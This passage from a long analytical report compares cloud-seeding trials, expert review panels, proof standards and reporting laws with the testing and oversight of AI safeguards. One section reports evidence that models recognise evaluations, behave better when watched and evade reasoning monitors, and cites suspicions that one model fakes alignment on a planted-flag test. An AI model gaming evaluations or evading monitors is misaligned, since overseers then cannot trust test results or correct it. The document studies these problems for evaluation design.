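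Graders can judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. A standard refusal message would reveal that the safeguard was active, just as FACE crews could sometimes guess from a cloud's growth that they had dropped the real flares. This matters less if the graders only judge whether the text would help an attacker, since a refusal clearly wouldn't.

The evaluator would register the primary endpoint and the exclusion rules before the first attack. If the safeguard crashes in 5 percent of sessions, a developer that drops those sessions is measuring its product at its best, even though customers will experience the crashes too. Wyoming's evaluators also measured cloud seeding at its best when they looked only at well-seeded storms.

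Randomising real customers is harder to justify, because switching off a safeguard could harm people outside the trial. Gabriel and Changnon's compromise for farmers, randomly choosing between two treatments so that nobody goes without, would suit a developer choosing between two filters. A developer adding a new filter could also give it to a random half of accounts first. Everyone would keep the existing protection, and the developer could compare the two halves fairly for a few weeks.

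Sample size is much less of an obstacle in testing AI safety products than it was in cloud seeding trials. To detect a drop in the attack success rate from 2 percent to 1 percent with 80 percent power, an evaluator needs about 2,400 attacks in each group, which software can send quickly. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.1 percent.

That bound holds only if the attacks are independent and typical of what real attackers will try. If the 3,000 attacks are rewordings of 30 basic tricks, and rewordings of the same trick nearly always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has in effect run 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. Attackers also adapt, so a safeguard's trial result goes out of date in a way that Israel 4's doesn't, and the evaluator has to keep recruiting people to look for new attacks.

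### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a cloud, an AI model might behave better when it is being measured, if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5 percent of the time in unrecognised tests and in real use. In 300 tests it would fail 1.5 times on average, with a 22 percent chance of no failures at all. If there were none, the evaluator would put the failure rate below 1 percent, when the rate in real use is 5 percent.

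This bears on the fall from 48 to 0 percent that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra. The company built the test itself, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's description of the method. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises, in which a "flag" is a piece of text that proves a break-in, and planted a second flag in the software surrounding the test. A model that went after the second flag had gone beyond its authorised target. The post questions whether Astra's clean record shows good behaviour or recognition of the test, and says that its author can't rule out that the model is faking. That is weak evidence of faking, but a capable model might well notice a planted flag.

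OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded. Counting these passages gives a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, since it might do so without writing it down. The problem seems to be growing. As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the card reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

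In September, Mowshowitz objected in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* to broad claims about alignment based on tests of everyday tasks, writing, "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." The same advice would have helped in Wyoming, where the trial found an effect of 3 percent but the headline said 5 to 15 percent.

Randomising a safeguard across real traffic avoids much of this, because real requests don't look like tests. But serious attacks are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, it takes 30 million requests to collect 3,000 harmful ones, and someone has to pick them out without relying on the filter under test.

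## National panels that reviewed the evidence

At the rate Israel 4 collected data, detecting a 5 percent increase in rain would take about 90 years. Governments have to decide sooner than that whether to pay for cloud seeding, so since the 1950s American officials have asked panels of experts to judge the available evidence. Members of most panels read the studies, question the researchers and report their conclusions, without running trials of their own.

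### How a panel works

The committee behind the National Research Council's 2003 report is a good example of the procedure because its members, its critics and a scientist who resigned from it have all written about it. The Council carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, a private body whose 1863 charter from Congress requires it to advise the federal government. Each study needs a sponsor, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, paid for this one under a contract.

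The sponsor's request becomes a written charge that limits what the committee may consider. Garstang, Bruintjes and colleagues recount in *Weather Modification* that NOAA wanted a review of the science, a list of the main uncertainties, directions for future research and operations, and ways to find out whether local seeding affects weather on a larger scale. The charge excluded legal and social questions. It also did not cover whether any particular company's seeding worked, so the committee had no reason to examine an operator's records and no power to demand them.

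The academy appointed ten scientists, most of them from universities and research institutes. They met four times in eight months and heard from federal and state officials, researchers and people who ran seeding programmes.

Nine outside experts then reviewed the draft. They included Daniel Rosenfeld, who had long defended Israeli seeding, and Joanne Simpson, who had pointed out that FACE-1's apparent success came from a handful of wet days. The academy publishes reviewers' names but keeps their comments confidential. Reviewers don't endorse the conclusions or see the final draft, and a separate scientist checks that the committee has considered their comments.

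Confidentiality lets reviewers be blunt about colleagues' work, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which objections the committee rejected. William Cotton of Colorado State University, one of the nine reviewers, was helping to write the cloud-seeding industry's public reply to the report a few months later. Readers can't tell whether he had already made the same points in his confidential review.

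### Eight verdicts

| Year | Panel | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Advisory Committee on Weather Control | Its own reanalysis of 12 commercial projects | 14 percent more winter precipitation on the west coast, nothing conclusive elsewhere |
| 1964 | Academy panel, preliminary report | Existing studies | No demonstrated gain from winter mountain storms |
| 1965 | National Science Foundation commission | Largely the academy panel's work | Some support for gains of about 10 percent from some clouds |
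| 1966 | Academy panel, final report | New analyses of operators' projects | Not conclusive, but grounds for optimism |
| 1973 | Academy panel | Randomised trials | Sometimes more precipitation, sometimes less, sometimes no change |
| 1978 | Weather Modification Advisory Board | Existing studies | Not yet established, but promising |
| 2003 | National Research Council committee | Existing studies | "No convincing scientific proof" |
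| 2024 | Government Accountability Office | Existing studies and interviews | Estimates from 0 to 20 percent |

In 1953, Congress created the committee that reported in 1957. Scientists had been arguing over the early experiments, and according to Changnon and Lambright's *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy*, private pilots and crop dusters with little knowledge of meteorology had failed to relieve the droughts of the early 1950s. The committee hired a statistician, Herbert Thom, who reanalysed the 12 projects with help from outside statisticians. The west coast result had a p-value of 0.01.

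Thom did the calculation instead of the operators, but they had not randomised their projects, so his baseline had the same weakness as theirs.

The academy's panel, chaired by Gordon MacDonald, was much more cautious in 1964. It saw little use in after-the-fact evaluations of "largely uncontrolled experiments" and thought that success might take decades. Two years later, it sponsored two such evaluations for its final report. One covered 14 short projects in the eastern United States and found signs of a positive effect. The other examined river runoff below four west coast projects with a combined 41 years of seeding and found an increase of about 12 percent (p = 0.04).

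The panel became more optimistic after it brought in new numbers that were weaker than they looked. If comparisons with past years can double the rate of false positives, as in the simulations that Hsu and Changnon cited, a p-value of 0.04 might really be 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The 1957 result would still pass, with a p-value of 0.02. The agreement between the two estimates, 14 and 12 percent, is less reassuring than it seems, because both came from non-randomised winter projects in the same region and could share a bias.

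The 1965 verdict hardly counts as a separate opinion. The National Science Foundation's commission wrote in its letter presenting the report that it had studied the physical science "primarily through cooperative liaison" with the academy's panel. The commission's chairman was also close to the subject. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Weather and Climate Modification*, Chamberlain (1966) gives his post as vice president of Colorado State University, whose scientists ran the Climax experiments.

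By 1973 the academy could draw on several randomised trials, whose results conflicted. The panel concluded that seeding could reduce precipitation as well as increase it, and called for better rules for identifying suitable clouds. Operators' data had mostly shown increases, but the randomised trials showed both increases and decreases, as expected if the true effect is small or varies from place to place.

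The Secretary of Commerce appointed the 1978 board under a 1976 law. The board wrote that the evidence lacked the objectivity and repeatability needed to establish a new technique, but it also described a usable technology for increasing rain and snow as "scientifically possible and within sight". Changnon and Lambright report that the board recommended a single national research programme led by NOAA, with a sizeable budget, but that Congress passed no law to create one.

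The 2003 committee called the board too optimistic, partly because nobody had carried out that programme. That explanation holds only if more research would have produced a working technology. But the committee conceded in its preface that research was as likely to show that deliberately changing a weather system was not currently possible or desirable.

Much of the best evidence had also weakened by 2003. FACE-2 had failed to confirm FACE-1, and outsiders' reanalyses had cast doubt on Climax and the two Israeli experiments. The National Research Council committee wrote that it was "very much in concurrence" with the academy's 1964 findings. It still accepted the scientific basis of seeding and saw "strong suggestions" of extra snow from winter clouds over mountains, so it did not conclude that seeding fails.

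The 2017 Idaho experiment made GAO more confident in 2024 about how seeding works, but no more certain about how much precipitation it adds.

New evidence explains only some of these changes. The panels also answered different questions: whether operators' records showed a gain, whether anyone had demonstrated one, whether the field deserved more research money, and how large the published estimates were. They required different levels of proof as well. Treating the eight verdicts as repeated measurements of one quantity therefore overstates how much the panels disagreed.

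### Summaries that went beyond the chapters

According to the executive summary of the 2003 report, "every assessment" since the academy's 1964 report had found scientific proof of cloud seeding's effectiveness lacking, with a few exceptions such as clearing cold fog. Roland List, a University of Toronto cloud physicist who had been a member of the committee, called this "a false statement" in *The Unfortunate Academy Report on Weather Modification*.

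The academy's 1964 and 1966 reports fit the sentence, as does the 1978 report. The 1973 report fits less clearly, because its panel referred to the "recent demonstration of both positive and negative effects" in summer-type clouds. The panel was claiming that seeding had been shown to have an effect, but not that it reliably adds rain.

The sentence does not hold once other bodies' statements are included. List quotes the World Meteorological Organization's 1975 congress, which held that a few experiments had "clearly demonstrated" an increase. He also cites the American Meteorological Society's 1998 statement that there was statistical evidence of gains of about 10 percent from mountain clouds, although scientists had not fully documented the physical causes. It is arguable whether the evidence described in 1998 amounts to proof, but the 1975 statement is plain. The committee knew that both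 organisations had published assessments, because its preface mentions them.

The starting date also strengthens the committee's sentence. If the committee had started with 1957, it would have had to explain the 14 percent. The academy's press release made a narrower claim, that all of the academy's own reports had found the science too weak to prove results, which is much easier to defend.

List was right about the record, but his examples don't show that seeding worked, because an assessment that finds proof can be mistaken. One example is a 1994 WMO statement that lists a long-running programme in the eastern Mediterranean, with gains of 13 to 15 percent, among the most widely accepted successes. These are evidently the Israeli figures. Four years earlier, Gabriel and Rosenfeld had published the crossover result for Israel 2, which showed no overall effect.

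GAO's summary has a similar fault. It attributes the range of 0 to 20 percent to the studies GAO reviewed, without specifying a season. In the body of the report, the range comes from a WMO review and applies only to winter seeding over mountains. The WMO review gave no range for warm-season seeding. GAO found some American studies that reported warm-season gains, but they lacked key information about statistical validity. A Texas water district that seeds summer storms could easily and mistakenly apply the summary's range to its own programme.

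People who quote a panel usually quote its summary. In both cases the detailed chapters were written more carefully than the summary, and someone could have caught the problem before publication by checking the summary against them line by line.

### Who should sit on a panel

List resigned in September 2002. The footnote in the published report gives only the date. By his own account, he left because he had concluded that he was out of step with the group and its chairman, not in protest at the verdict. After a series of meetings the committee had not written a sentence, so he drafted an executive summary and sent it to the other members, but nobody replied.

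His draft was about as critical of cloud seeding as the final report. He wrote that only a handful of properly evaluated experiments worldwide had produced rain or snow, that nobody had proven success against hail, and that the field's reputation was at "an all-time low". The main difference was that he wanted a new laboratory and about $200 million a year for research.

List's later criticisms were about the quality of the review. He thought the committee had judged seeding by outdated criteria, which he had helped write at WMO in the 1970s. He also said its appendix on statistics left out Ruben Gabriel's work on pooling several experiments and analysing them as one. List estimated that four projects running in parallel might give an answer in about two years instead of five to seven. Pooling requires seeding to have a similar effect in every location, which was in doubt, but a review of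 methods should probably have discussed pooling.

The seeding industry objected to the committee's membership. Boe and colleagues complained that it had "no members from the operations community" and that its experience of seeding dated mostly from the 1970s. They thought this explained why the committee had so little to offer on hail and winter snow. They were right about the membership. None of the ten members worked for a seeding company or a sponsor, and Roscoe Braham, one of the most experienced, had run Project Whitetop some forty years earlier.

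That doesn't mean a seller should have had a seat, because members vote on the conclusions and an operator would have been voting on its own product. The trade's panel of six, which its members described as balanced, illustrates the problem. Boe worked for a seeding company, Byron Marler worked for a power utility that seeds clouds, and George Bomar administered Texas's grants for seeding.

The 2003 committee had interests of a different kind. Two of its ten members worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and the report suggested both that organisation and a laboratory belonging to NOAA, the sponsor, as focal points for new research. According to List, NOAA's administrator had told the earlier workshop group that he was considering a programme of around $200 million a year. A verdict of "unproven but promising" is the most likely to attract research funding. There is no evidence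 that these interests influenced the committee, and the trials support its finding of no convincing proof, but readers have more reason to be wary of its call for money.

A panel can also be less independent of the literature than it looks if its members wrote some of that literature. Roelof Bruintjes was on the committee, which probably explains why the report's appendix judges Climax in almost the same words as his 1999 review.

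Three committee members met four members of the trade's panel in May 2004 and wrote a joint article with them. In it, Garstang and colleagues found that the two sides differed on the main conclusion "in emphasis rather than substance" and that both wanted more research. They added that the committee had been advising NOAA on a possible federal programme and "was not making judgments" about commercial or state seeding. That is a fair reading of the committee's charge. But the committee had written that there was no convincing proof for intentional weather modification in general, and newspapers naturally took that as a verdict on what companies were selling.

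GAO handled operators differently in its 2024 assessment, which two members of Congress requested and GAO's own staff wrote. The staff interviewed officials, seven academic researchers, six private companies and five nonprofits, visited four sites, and held a two-day online meeting with 16 experts. At least six of the 16, including Boe and the president of the Weather Modification Association, worked for organisations that carried out, sponsored or promoted seeding. GAO checked the experts for conflicts of interest and decided that the design of the meeting could deal with those that mattered. It offered the draft to 14 of the experts, and nine sent comments.

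Under this arrangement, operators could correct errors about their work but did not decide the conclusions. GAO's warning about operators who evaluate themselves stayed in the final report. But GAO did no reanalysis, so it could only report the range of other people's estimates. It also listed five policy options without assessing whether they were feasible or worth the cost.

### Three years for one report

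The workshop that led to the 2003 report took place in November 2000. The committee first met about a year later, and the report came out in October 2003, 35 months after the workshop. Outside review accounts for part of that time, and so does slow writing, if List is right that no text existed after several meetings. GAO took twelve months. The trade's panel could write quickly because it was small and its members largely agreed beforehand. It began work in November 2003 and finished its reply in early February.

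The passage of three years did little harm in cloud seeding, because operators were using much the same silver iodide in 2003 as in 2000 and few new trials had finished in between.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, it would release about 17 versions during a study as long as the academy's and about six during one as long as GAO's. A three-year panel that began in late 2023 would now be reporting on questions chosen when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model.

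A panel that works slowly, like a slow reanalysis, would do better to study developers' methods than their products. It could spend a year examining whether a developer's refusal rates predict how often real attackers succeed, and the answer would still be useful after the models in the study were no longer in use.

### What AI panels may examine

The closest AI equivalent to these panels is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Some thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD have nominated members of its advisory panel. The report's purpose is to bring together existing scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, and it doesn't recommend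 policies.

They also do not rule on whether a named company's safeguard works as advertised. They can discuss a company's published results but cannot demand its private ones. The second edition, from February 2026, noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice make biological weapons. That information comes from the developers. To find out how often those safeguards fail, someone would have to test them or regrade the developers' transcripts.

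The report has already had trouble keeping up with the field. Writing on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much higher scores for a new model called o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. Because one report a year was too slow, the team has since issued shorter updates between editions, though these don't give it any more access. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, also to assess existing research.

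The National Academies have also worked on AI evaluation at the request of particular agencies. For a 2023 report, the US Air Force asked a committee how to test systems that contain AI and how its own methods compared with industry's. The committee advised on testing practice and was not asked to check suppliers' figures.

That limit came more from the committee's assigned task than from the law. Federal agencies may rely on an academy committee's advice only if the academy meets conditions Congress set in 1997. It must publish the proposed members' names for comment, disclose any unavoidable conflicts of interest, and generally hold its evidence-gathering meetings in public. The law makes exceptions for material the government could keep secret itself, including trade secrets. A committee could therefore accept a developer's confidential test records if a sponsor asked for such a study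 and the developer agreed to hand over the records.

The committee could follow the example of Thom's 1957 work by hiring statisticians to regrade a random sample of transcripts from several developers by one set of rules, then publishing the corrected failure rates without the dangerous text. Developers would be volunteering their records, so those with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to refuse, and the average failure rate among the rest would be misleadingly low. The committee could at least publish a list of the companies it asked and mark which ones declined.

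Choosing panel members would be harder for AI than it was for cloud seeding in 2003. A retired professor could still know most of what mattered about silver iodide, but much of the recent knowledge about the most capable AI models belongs to employees of the companies that sell them. GAO used cloud seeding operators as witnesses, who commented on a draft that others wrote. Giving AI developers' staff the same role seems better than either excluding them or giving them a vote.

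## How much proof to require before relying on a claim

In 2003, a National Research Council committee found "no convincing scientific proof" for cloud seeding. The industry objected to the word "proof" as much as to the committee's reading of the evidence. The argument lasted about two years and reached the US Senate. Both sides made valid points, because they were answering different questions.

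### What the committee meant by proof

The National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification* called for objective, repeatable and predictable results, with independent confirmation and strong physical and statistical evidence. In practice, researchers had to choose at random which clouds to seed, other experiments had to show the same effect, and scientists had to understand how seeding led to rain.

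The committee asked for replication because researchers often searched their data after a trial, found extra rain in part of it, and proposed a mechanism to explain it. In trials of salt particles in South Africa, Mexico and Thailand, the extra rain came later than the researchers had predicted, so they suggested a different mechanism, which then needed its own trial.

The committee applied these rules flexibly. When early experimenters dropped dry ice into flat, uniform layers of supercooled cloud, ice appeared where and when theory predicted, and they could repeat the test at will, so the committee saw no need for elaborate statistics. It also accepted that seeding clears cold fog at airports. It demanded more evidence for claims about rain because rain clouds vary far more.

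### The trade's answer

Boe and colleagues replied for the Weather Modification Association that few claims about the atmosphere could meet this standard. They added that human-caused climate change would fail it too, yet the committee had written of "ample evidence" for it. List, who had resigned from the committee, also complained of a "double standard". He noted that experimenters were trying to detect gains of 10 to 20 percent with gauges that could be wrong by 10 to 12 percent in widespread rain and by more than 50 percent in showers.

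The gauge errors matter less than they seem to, because they affect seeded and unseeded storms alike and partly average out. List's suggestion to follow medicine was better. He would accept a randomised trial that measured rain on the ground, as long as other trials confirmed it, even if nobody fully understood the physics. But he counted Israel 1 as a success even though Israel 2 had failed to confirm it.

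The association's other argument was about the decision to buy seeding. Suppose a sponsor thinks seeding has an 80 percent chance of adding 10 percent more rain, and the extra water would be worth ten times what the seeding costs. Boe and colleagues thought such a sponsor would probably go ahead, and few people would call that unreasonable.

Michael Garstang, the committee's chairman, defended its position at a Senate hearing in November 2005. His *Critical Issues in Weather Modification* (2005) called it "premature to initiate large-scale operational weather modification programs" and asked for basic research first. Thomas DeFelice, a past president of the association, listed six differences between scientists and operators, starting with how they interpret proof. Senator Jim DeMint asked whether the country was spending $25 million a year without quantitative data showing that seeding worked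 (US Senate, *Weather Modification and S. 517*, 2006). Joseph Golden, who had managed NOAA's research programme on seeding until Congress ended it in 1995, answered that the operators did their own evaluation.

Golden and DeFelice both supported seeding, but neither wanted the bill under discussion to fund routine operations, so the two sides were close on federal spending.

In the earlier joint article by members of both panels, Garstang and colleagues explained that the committee had used the normal scientific criteria for proof, while the association took proof to mean "sufficient evidence to justify action". They agreed that evidence could justify action without being scientific proof.

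### Would climate change fail the same test?

The association's comparison is literally correct, since nobody can add greenhouse gases to a randomly chosen half of a set of Earths or rerun the twentieth century. But randomisation is only one way to rule out other explanations, such as naturally wetter storms on seeded days, and climate scientists have other methods. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, which is what measurements show. A brighter sun should warm both. Seeding leaves no comparable pattern in snow gauge measurements. Traces of silver can show that the smoke reached the snow, but not how much snow would have fallen without seeding.

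Unlike climate scientists, cloud seeders can run randomised trials. The lack of a good trial counts more against a claim when somebody could have run one. The trials that seeders did run gave conflicting results.

The two claims also differed in how specific they were. The committee accepted that seeding changes clouds, which is closer to the claim that people are changing the climate. Saying that seeding added 10 percent to one valley's snow is more like saying that greenhouse gases added 10 percent to one valley's rain last winter, which climate scientists would find much harder to show than that people are changing the climate.

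The association had a stronger case in 2004 than it would have today. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, called it only "likely" (a 66 to 90 percent chance) that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming. By its 2013 report, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, it was at least 95 percent sure that people were the main cause. The IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers*, from 2021, call it "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet, although that sentence doesn't specify by how much. Over the same period scientists learned more about how seeding works, but the trials in Wyoming and Israel found no clear effect. The comparison is a little unfair to seeding, because greenhouse gases kept accumulating, which made their effect easier to detect.

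List was right that the committee accepted the climate claim without discussing the evidence for it. The committee could have avoided much of the quarrel by listing the other explanations for each claim and saying which ones the evidence ruled out.

### Established, or worth acting on

Whether seeding has been proven to work is a separate question from whether a district should pay for it. The committee recognised this when it wrote, in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, that insurance records showing less crop damage might motivate hail programmes but did not prove that they worked. It expected sponsors to keep weighing costs against likely benefits, with a good deal of speculation.

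But calling large programmes premature is advice about what to do, and the National Research Council committee acknowledged that it had not investigated costs and benefits. The association made the opposite mistake by citing the growing number of seeding programmes as evidence that seeding works. The growth shows only that more people were willing to pay for it.

Courts use different standards of proof for different purposes. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* that civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, while climate scientists typically hold themselves to a higher standard. List described a statistical method by Ruben Gabriel that lets each user set their own goal for accepting a result, because an insurer, a power company and a farming district have different things at stake.

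A simple calculation shows how the stakes set the threshold. All the sums of money and probabilities in the examples below are invented. Suppose seeding costs a district $0.5 million and yields water worth $2 million if it works. The district gains $1.5 million if it is right to buy and loses $0.5 million if it is wrong. It breaks even when

chance of working = loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

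or 0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), which is 25 percent. At a 40 percent chance, the district should expect to gain $0.3 million on average, even though nobody would call a 40 percent chance proof.

A buyer can't work out the chance that seeding works from a p-value alone, such as Wyoming's 0.28, because that chance also depends on a starting estimate from other evidence. Suppose a district starts with an estimate of 50 percent, and a trial then fails to detect an effect. The trial had a 50 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The district should lower its estimate to about 34 percent and still buy. After a second such failure, it should lower its estimate to about 22 percent and stop buying.

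The threshold also depends on what else the money could buy. If the district could spend the same $0.5 million on canal repairs that were certain to save $1 million worth of water, seeding would need a 50 percent chance of working to be the better choice. In the association's example, where the water is worth ten times the cost, the threshold is only 10 percent. But if seeding adds 3 percent more rain instead of 10, the water is worth about three times the cost and the threshold rises to 33 percent. The seller often estimates both the chance of success and the size of the gain, and optimistic estimates can make almost any purchase look sensible.

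### The same sum for a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard lets a developer release a product worth $2 million, but a failure would cost $200 million. To break even on average, the developer needs the chance that the safeguard works to be 200 / (2 + 200), or about 99 percent. At 95 percent, releasing the product loses $8.1 million on average.

| Decision (invented figures) | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even chance |
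|---|---|---|---|
| Buy seeding | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | 25% |
| Buy seeding instead of repairing canals | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| Rely on the safeguard | $2 million | $200 million | 99% |
| Rely on it, with a worse failure | $2 million | $20 billion | 99.99% |

Requiring 95 percent certainty would therefore be too strict for rain and too lax for this safeguard. The mistakes also differ in how easily people can undo them. Boe and colleagues noted that a sponsor can stop seeding without having made large investments. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but can't recall a copy that outsiders have downloaded, or undo an attack.

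A developer could fairly object that $2 million is far too low a value for a useful AI model. If the release were worth $50 million, the threshold would fall to 80 percent, so nobody can set a threshold by looking only at possible harm. But the developer may not bear the whole loss. If the release were worth $2 million and the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the $200 million loss, its own threshold would be 91 percent, while the threshold for everyone together would still be 99 percent.

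The 99 percent here is the chance that no catastrophic failure happens, which is much harder to achieve than blocking 99 percent of attacks. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all of 1,000 independent attempts, a safeguard can let through only about 1 in 100,000. An evaluator would need about 300,000 realistic attacks without a failure to show a rate that low at 95 percent confidence. Testing alone will rarely provide that, so the developer also needs evidence that few people will try, that other defences will catch some of those who do, or that the model couldn't help them much.

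### When a weak safeguard is better than none

An unreliable safeguard can still be worth having. Suppose a developer will release a model with or without a filter, and the model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 million disaster. The expected loss is $4 million. A filter that halves the risk saves $2 million on average, so it is worth buying for $500,000 even though it would fail to prevent half of the disasters. Requiring 99 percent reliability would rule out this filter and leave the risk at 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

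This reasoning fails if the developer releases the model only because it has the filter. Suppose its existing model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing the disaster, for an expected loss of $0.2 million. A new model is worth $2 million more to its users but carries a 4 percent risk, which the filter cuts to 2 percent. Replacing the old model with the filtered new one raises the expected loss by $3.8 million, more than the $2 million benefit. The filter would have to remove almost three-quarters of the new model's risk for the release to break even.

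An evaluator needs to know what the developer would do without the safeguard. Anthropic cited strong safeguards as the reason it could offer its latest Claude Fable model to everyone, so an evaluator of that claim would need to compare this release with offering the model less widely. It would not have been enough to show that the model was safer with the safeguards than without them.

### What AI developers count as enough

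The large AI developers set their own thresholds in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. These describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protection it would then need. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards on such a model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how unlikely such harm must be. For a loss of $200 billion and a benefit of $2 billion, the break-even chance would again be 99 percent.

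Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for evidence that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level, and an internal body decides whether the evidence is adequate. Anthropic's policy at that time was more specific about testing, requiring staff to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Someone could run that test, but one reader might take "highly unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another 0.1 percent. The IPCC assigns a probability range to each such phrase, and its "extremely unlikely" means a chance of less than 5 percent. A safeguard that was extremely unlikely to fail by that definition could still fall short of the 99 percent in the example.

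Anthropic required less evidence to add protections than to leave them out. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. This approach makes sense because unnecessary protections block some requests, while missing protections could lead to deaths.

Competition can lower these thresholds. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, partly because rivals might not stop. Holding back achieves less if the danger will exist anyway, but a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to overestimate how dangerous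 and how widely available its rivals' models are.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This structure makes the reasoning easier to check, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example for AI misuse in 2025. In it, a hypothetical developer pays people to attack its safeguards, measures how much effort a successful attack takes, and uses a mathematical model to estimate how much harm requiring that effort would prevent. The attack tests are firmer evidence than the estimate, which also depends on how many people would try and how soon they would give up, and nobody knows either well.

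Each extra step also adds doubt. If a safety case needs five independent claims to be true and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, it can be only about 77 percent sure that all five are true. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, it would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of each claim.

Older industries often state the highest risk they will accept as a number. Britain's safety regulator has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that a hazardous plant should normally impose on a member of the public. AI developers lack the decades of failure records behind such limits, so any figure they chose would be partly a guess, but they already make the same guess whenever they call a risk acceptable. If they published the figure before testing began, outsiders could check whether the tests were large enough to support it.

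## Laws that make vendors report

AI developers choose whether to publish a limit on acceptable risk, and can leave out whatever they would rather not discuss. Governments can remove that choice by making sellers file reports. The United States has required reports from cloud seeders for more than fifty years. California and the European Union now require them from AI developers, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027.

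### The 1971 law

The National Science Foundation introduced the first federal reporting rule for cloud seeders in 1966, under powers Congress had given it in 1958. The rule lapsed in 1968, when Congress rewrote the foundation's charter and took away its weather modification work without giving that work to another agency. For about four years after that, operators' reports to the federal government were voluntary.

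Congress filled the gap with Public Law 92-205, passed in December 1971. Under the text published by GPO, the government's printing office, nobody may modify the weather in the United States without submitting reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated the job to NOAA. The law covers companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments, but not people working for the federal government. An operator files an initial report at least 10 days before starting, with the planned dates, safety information and a map of the target and control areas. The final report, due within 45 days after the operator finishes, gives the amount of each substance released and the number of days of seeding in each month.

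These reports don't show whether the seeding worked. The map marks the control area, but the operator doesn't have to report how much snow fell there. Hill could have checked the Utah figure with only a count of seeding days per month, but the reanalyses of the Israeli experiments needed the exact days.

The Secretary must make the reports public as far as practicable but withhold trade secrets, except that other federal agencies can see those secrets, a court can order their disclosure under protection, and the public can see them if its health or safety requires it. The Secretary may also subpoena records and inspect an operator's premises. Anyone convicted of knowingly and wilfully breaking the reporting rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, which would be over $60,000 today if it had kept up with inflation.

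Congress authorised $200,000 a year for this work for most of the 1970s, smaller sums for a few years in the 1980s, and nothing after fiscal year 1988. NOAA now pays for it out of a research budget that has many other uses.

### What GAO found in the files

In February 2025, NOAA's public database held 1,084 files. For its audit *NOAA Should Strengthen Oversight to Ensure Reliable Information* (2026), GAO drew a random sample of 111 files, which contained 169 reports, and checked them by hand for 16 required items.

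| Finding | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reports with at least one error | 78% | 68 to 86% |
| Interim and final reports with at least one error | 21% | 13 to 31% |
| Initial reports with no map | 32% | 23 to 43% |
| Initial reports with an incomplete map | 36% | 27 to 47% |

An error here means a required item was missing or incomplete, and a missing file number counted the same as a missing map. GAO did not test whether the entries were true, so an operator that filled every box with invented numbers would have passed. Not all the errors were the operators' fault. Attachments such as maps are easy to lose, and two operators showed GAO evidence that they had submitted reports that were not in the database. The 78 percent therefore measures the state of the archive better than it measures the operators' honesty.

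Many reports are missing from the database. The oldest one there dates from 1999, and NOAA officials could not say where some of the earlier ones were. The law requires the Secretary to publish summaries "from time to time", but the last one came out in 1989. When GAO compared the database with public records in ten states, it found that four states had reported activities that were not in the database.

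Nobody knows how much seeding goes unreported, because NOAA does not look for it. NOAA officials said they had contacted operators after others pointed out missing reports, but had never imposed a fine. One state official told GAO that without accountability there was "no oversight and really…no reason to report".

NOAA's reporting forms have hardly changed since 1974. They have a space for the amount of each chemical used but none for the unit, so one operator could enter grams and another pounds. Operators that burn flares have to decide for themselves whether to report the weight of the active material or of the whole flare. Nobody can add up such figures reliably, and some NOAA officials said they don't use the database in the agency's forecasting or modelling.

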